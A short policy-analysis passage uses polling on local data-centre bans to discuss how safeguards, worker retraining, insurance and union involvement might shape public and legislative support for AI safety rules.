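The AI Policy Institute's questions about data centres show that people can become less hostile when they get something in return. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI rules, 57% of voters wanted to ban data centres from their area. When the alternative came with safeguards, support for a ban fell to 38%. But the safeguards combined safety rules with job protections such as retraining, so we can't tell from the poll which of them reduced support for the ban. If retraining alone had the same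 effect, a company could win a town's support without making its AI any safer. A poll that offered the two separately would let us compare their effects.

Insurance could also win new supporters for safety rules. Some people might lose their jobs because of strict rules, for instance at a company that had to delay a product, and a good safety net would protect them too. Since arguments about cost do the most to reduce support for regulation, reducing the income people would lose might strengthen the coalition for it.

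The greater danger is probably that organised groups would stop pushing for safety rules. Millions of people may tell pollsters they want such rules without contacting a politician, whereas unions have staff, money and members who vote. A union that won generous benefits and a say in the workplace might reasonably move on to other priorities. Polls would barely change, but the loss of union pressure could matter a great deal when a legislature votes on AI safety. Putting benefits and safety rules in the same bill would keep the union involved until the bill passed, but it would also give opponents of either one a reason to vote against both.
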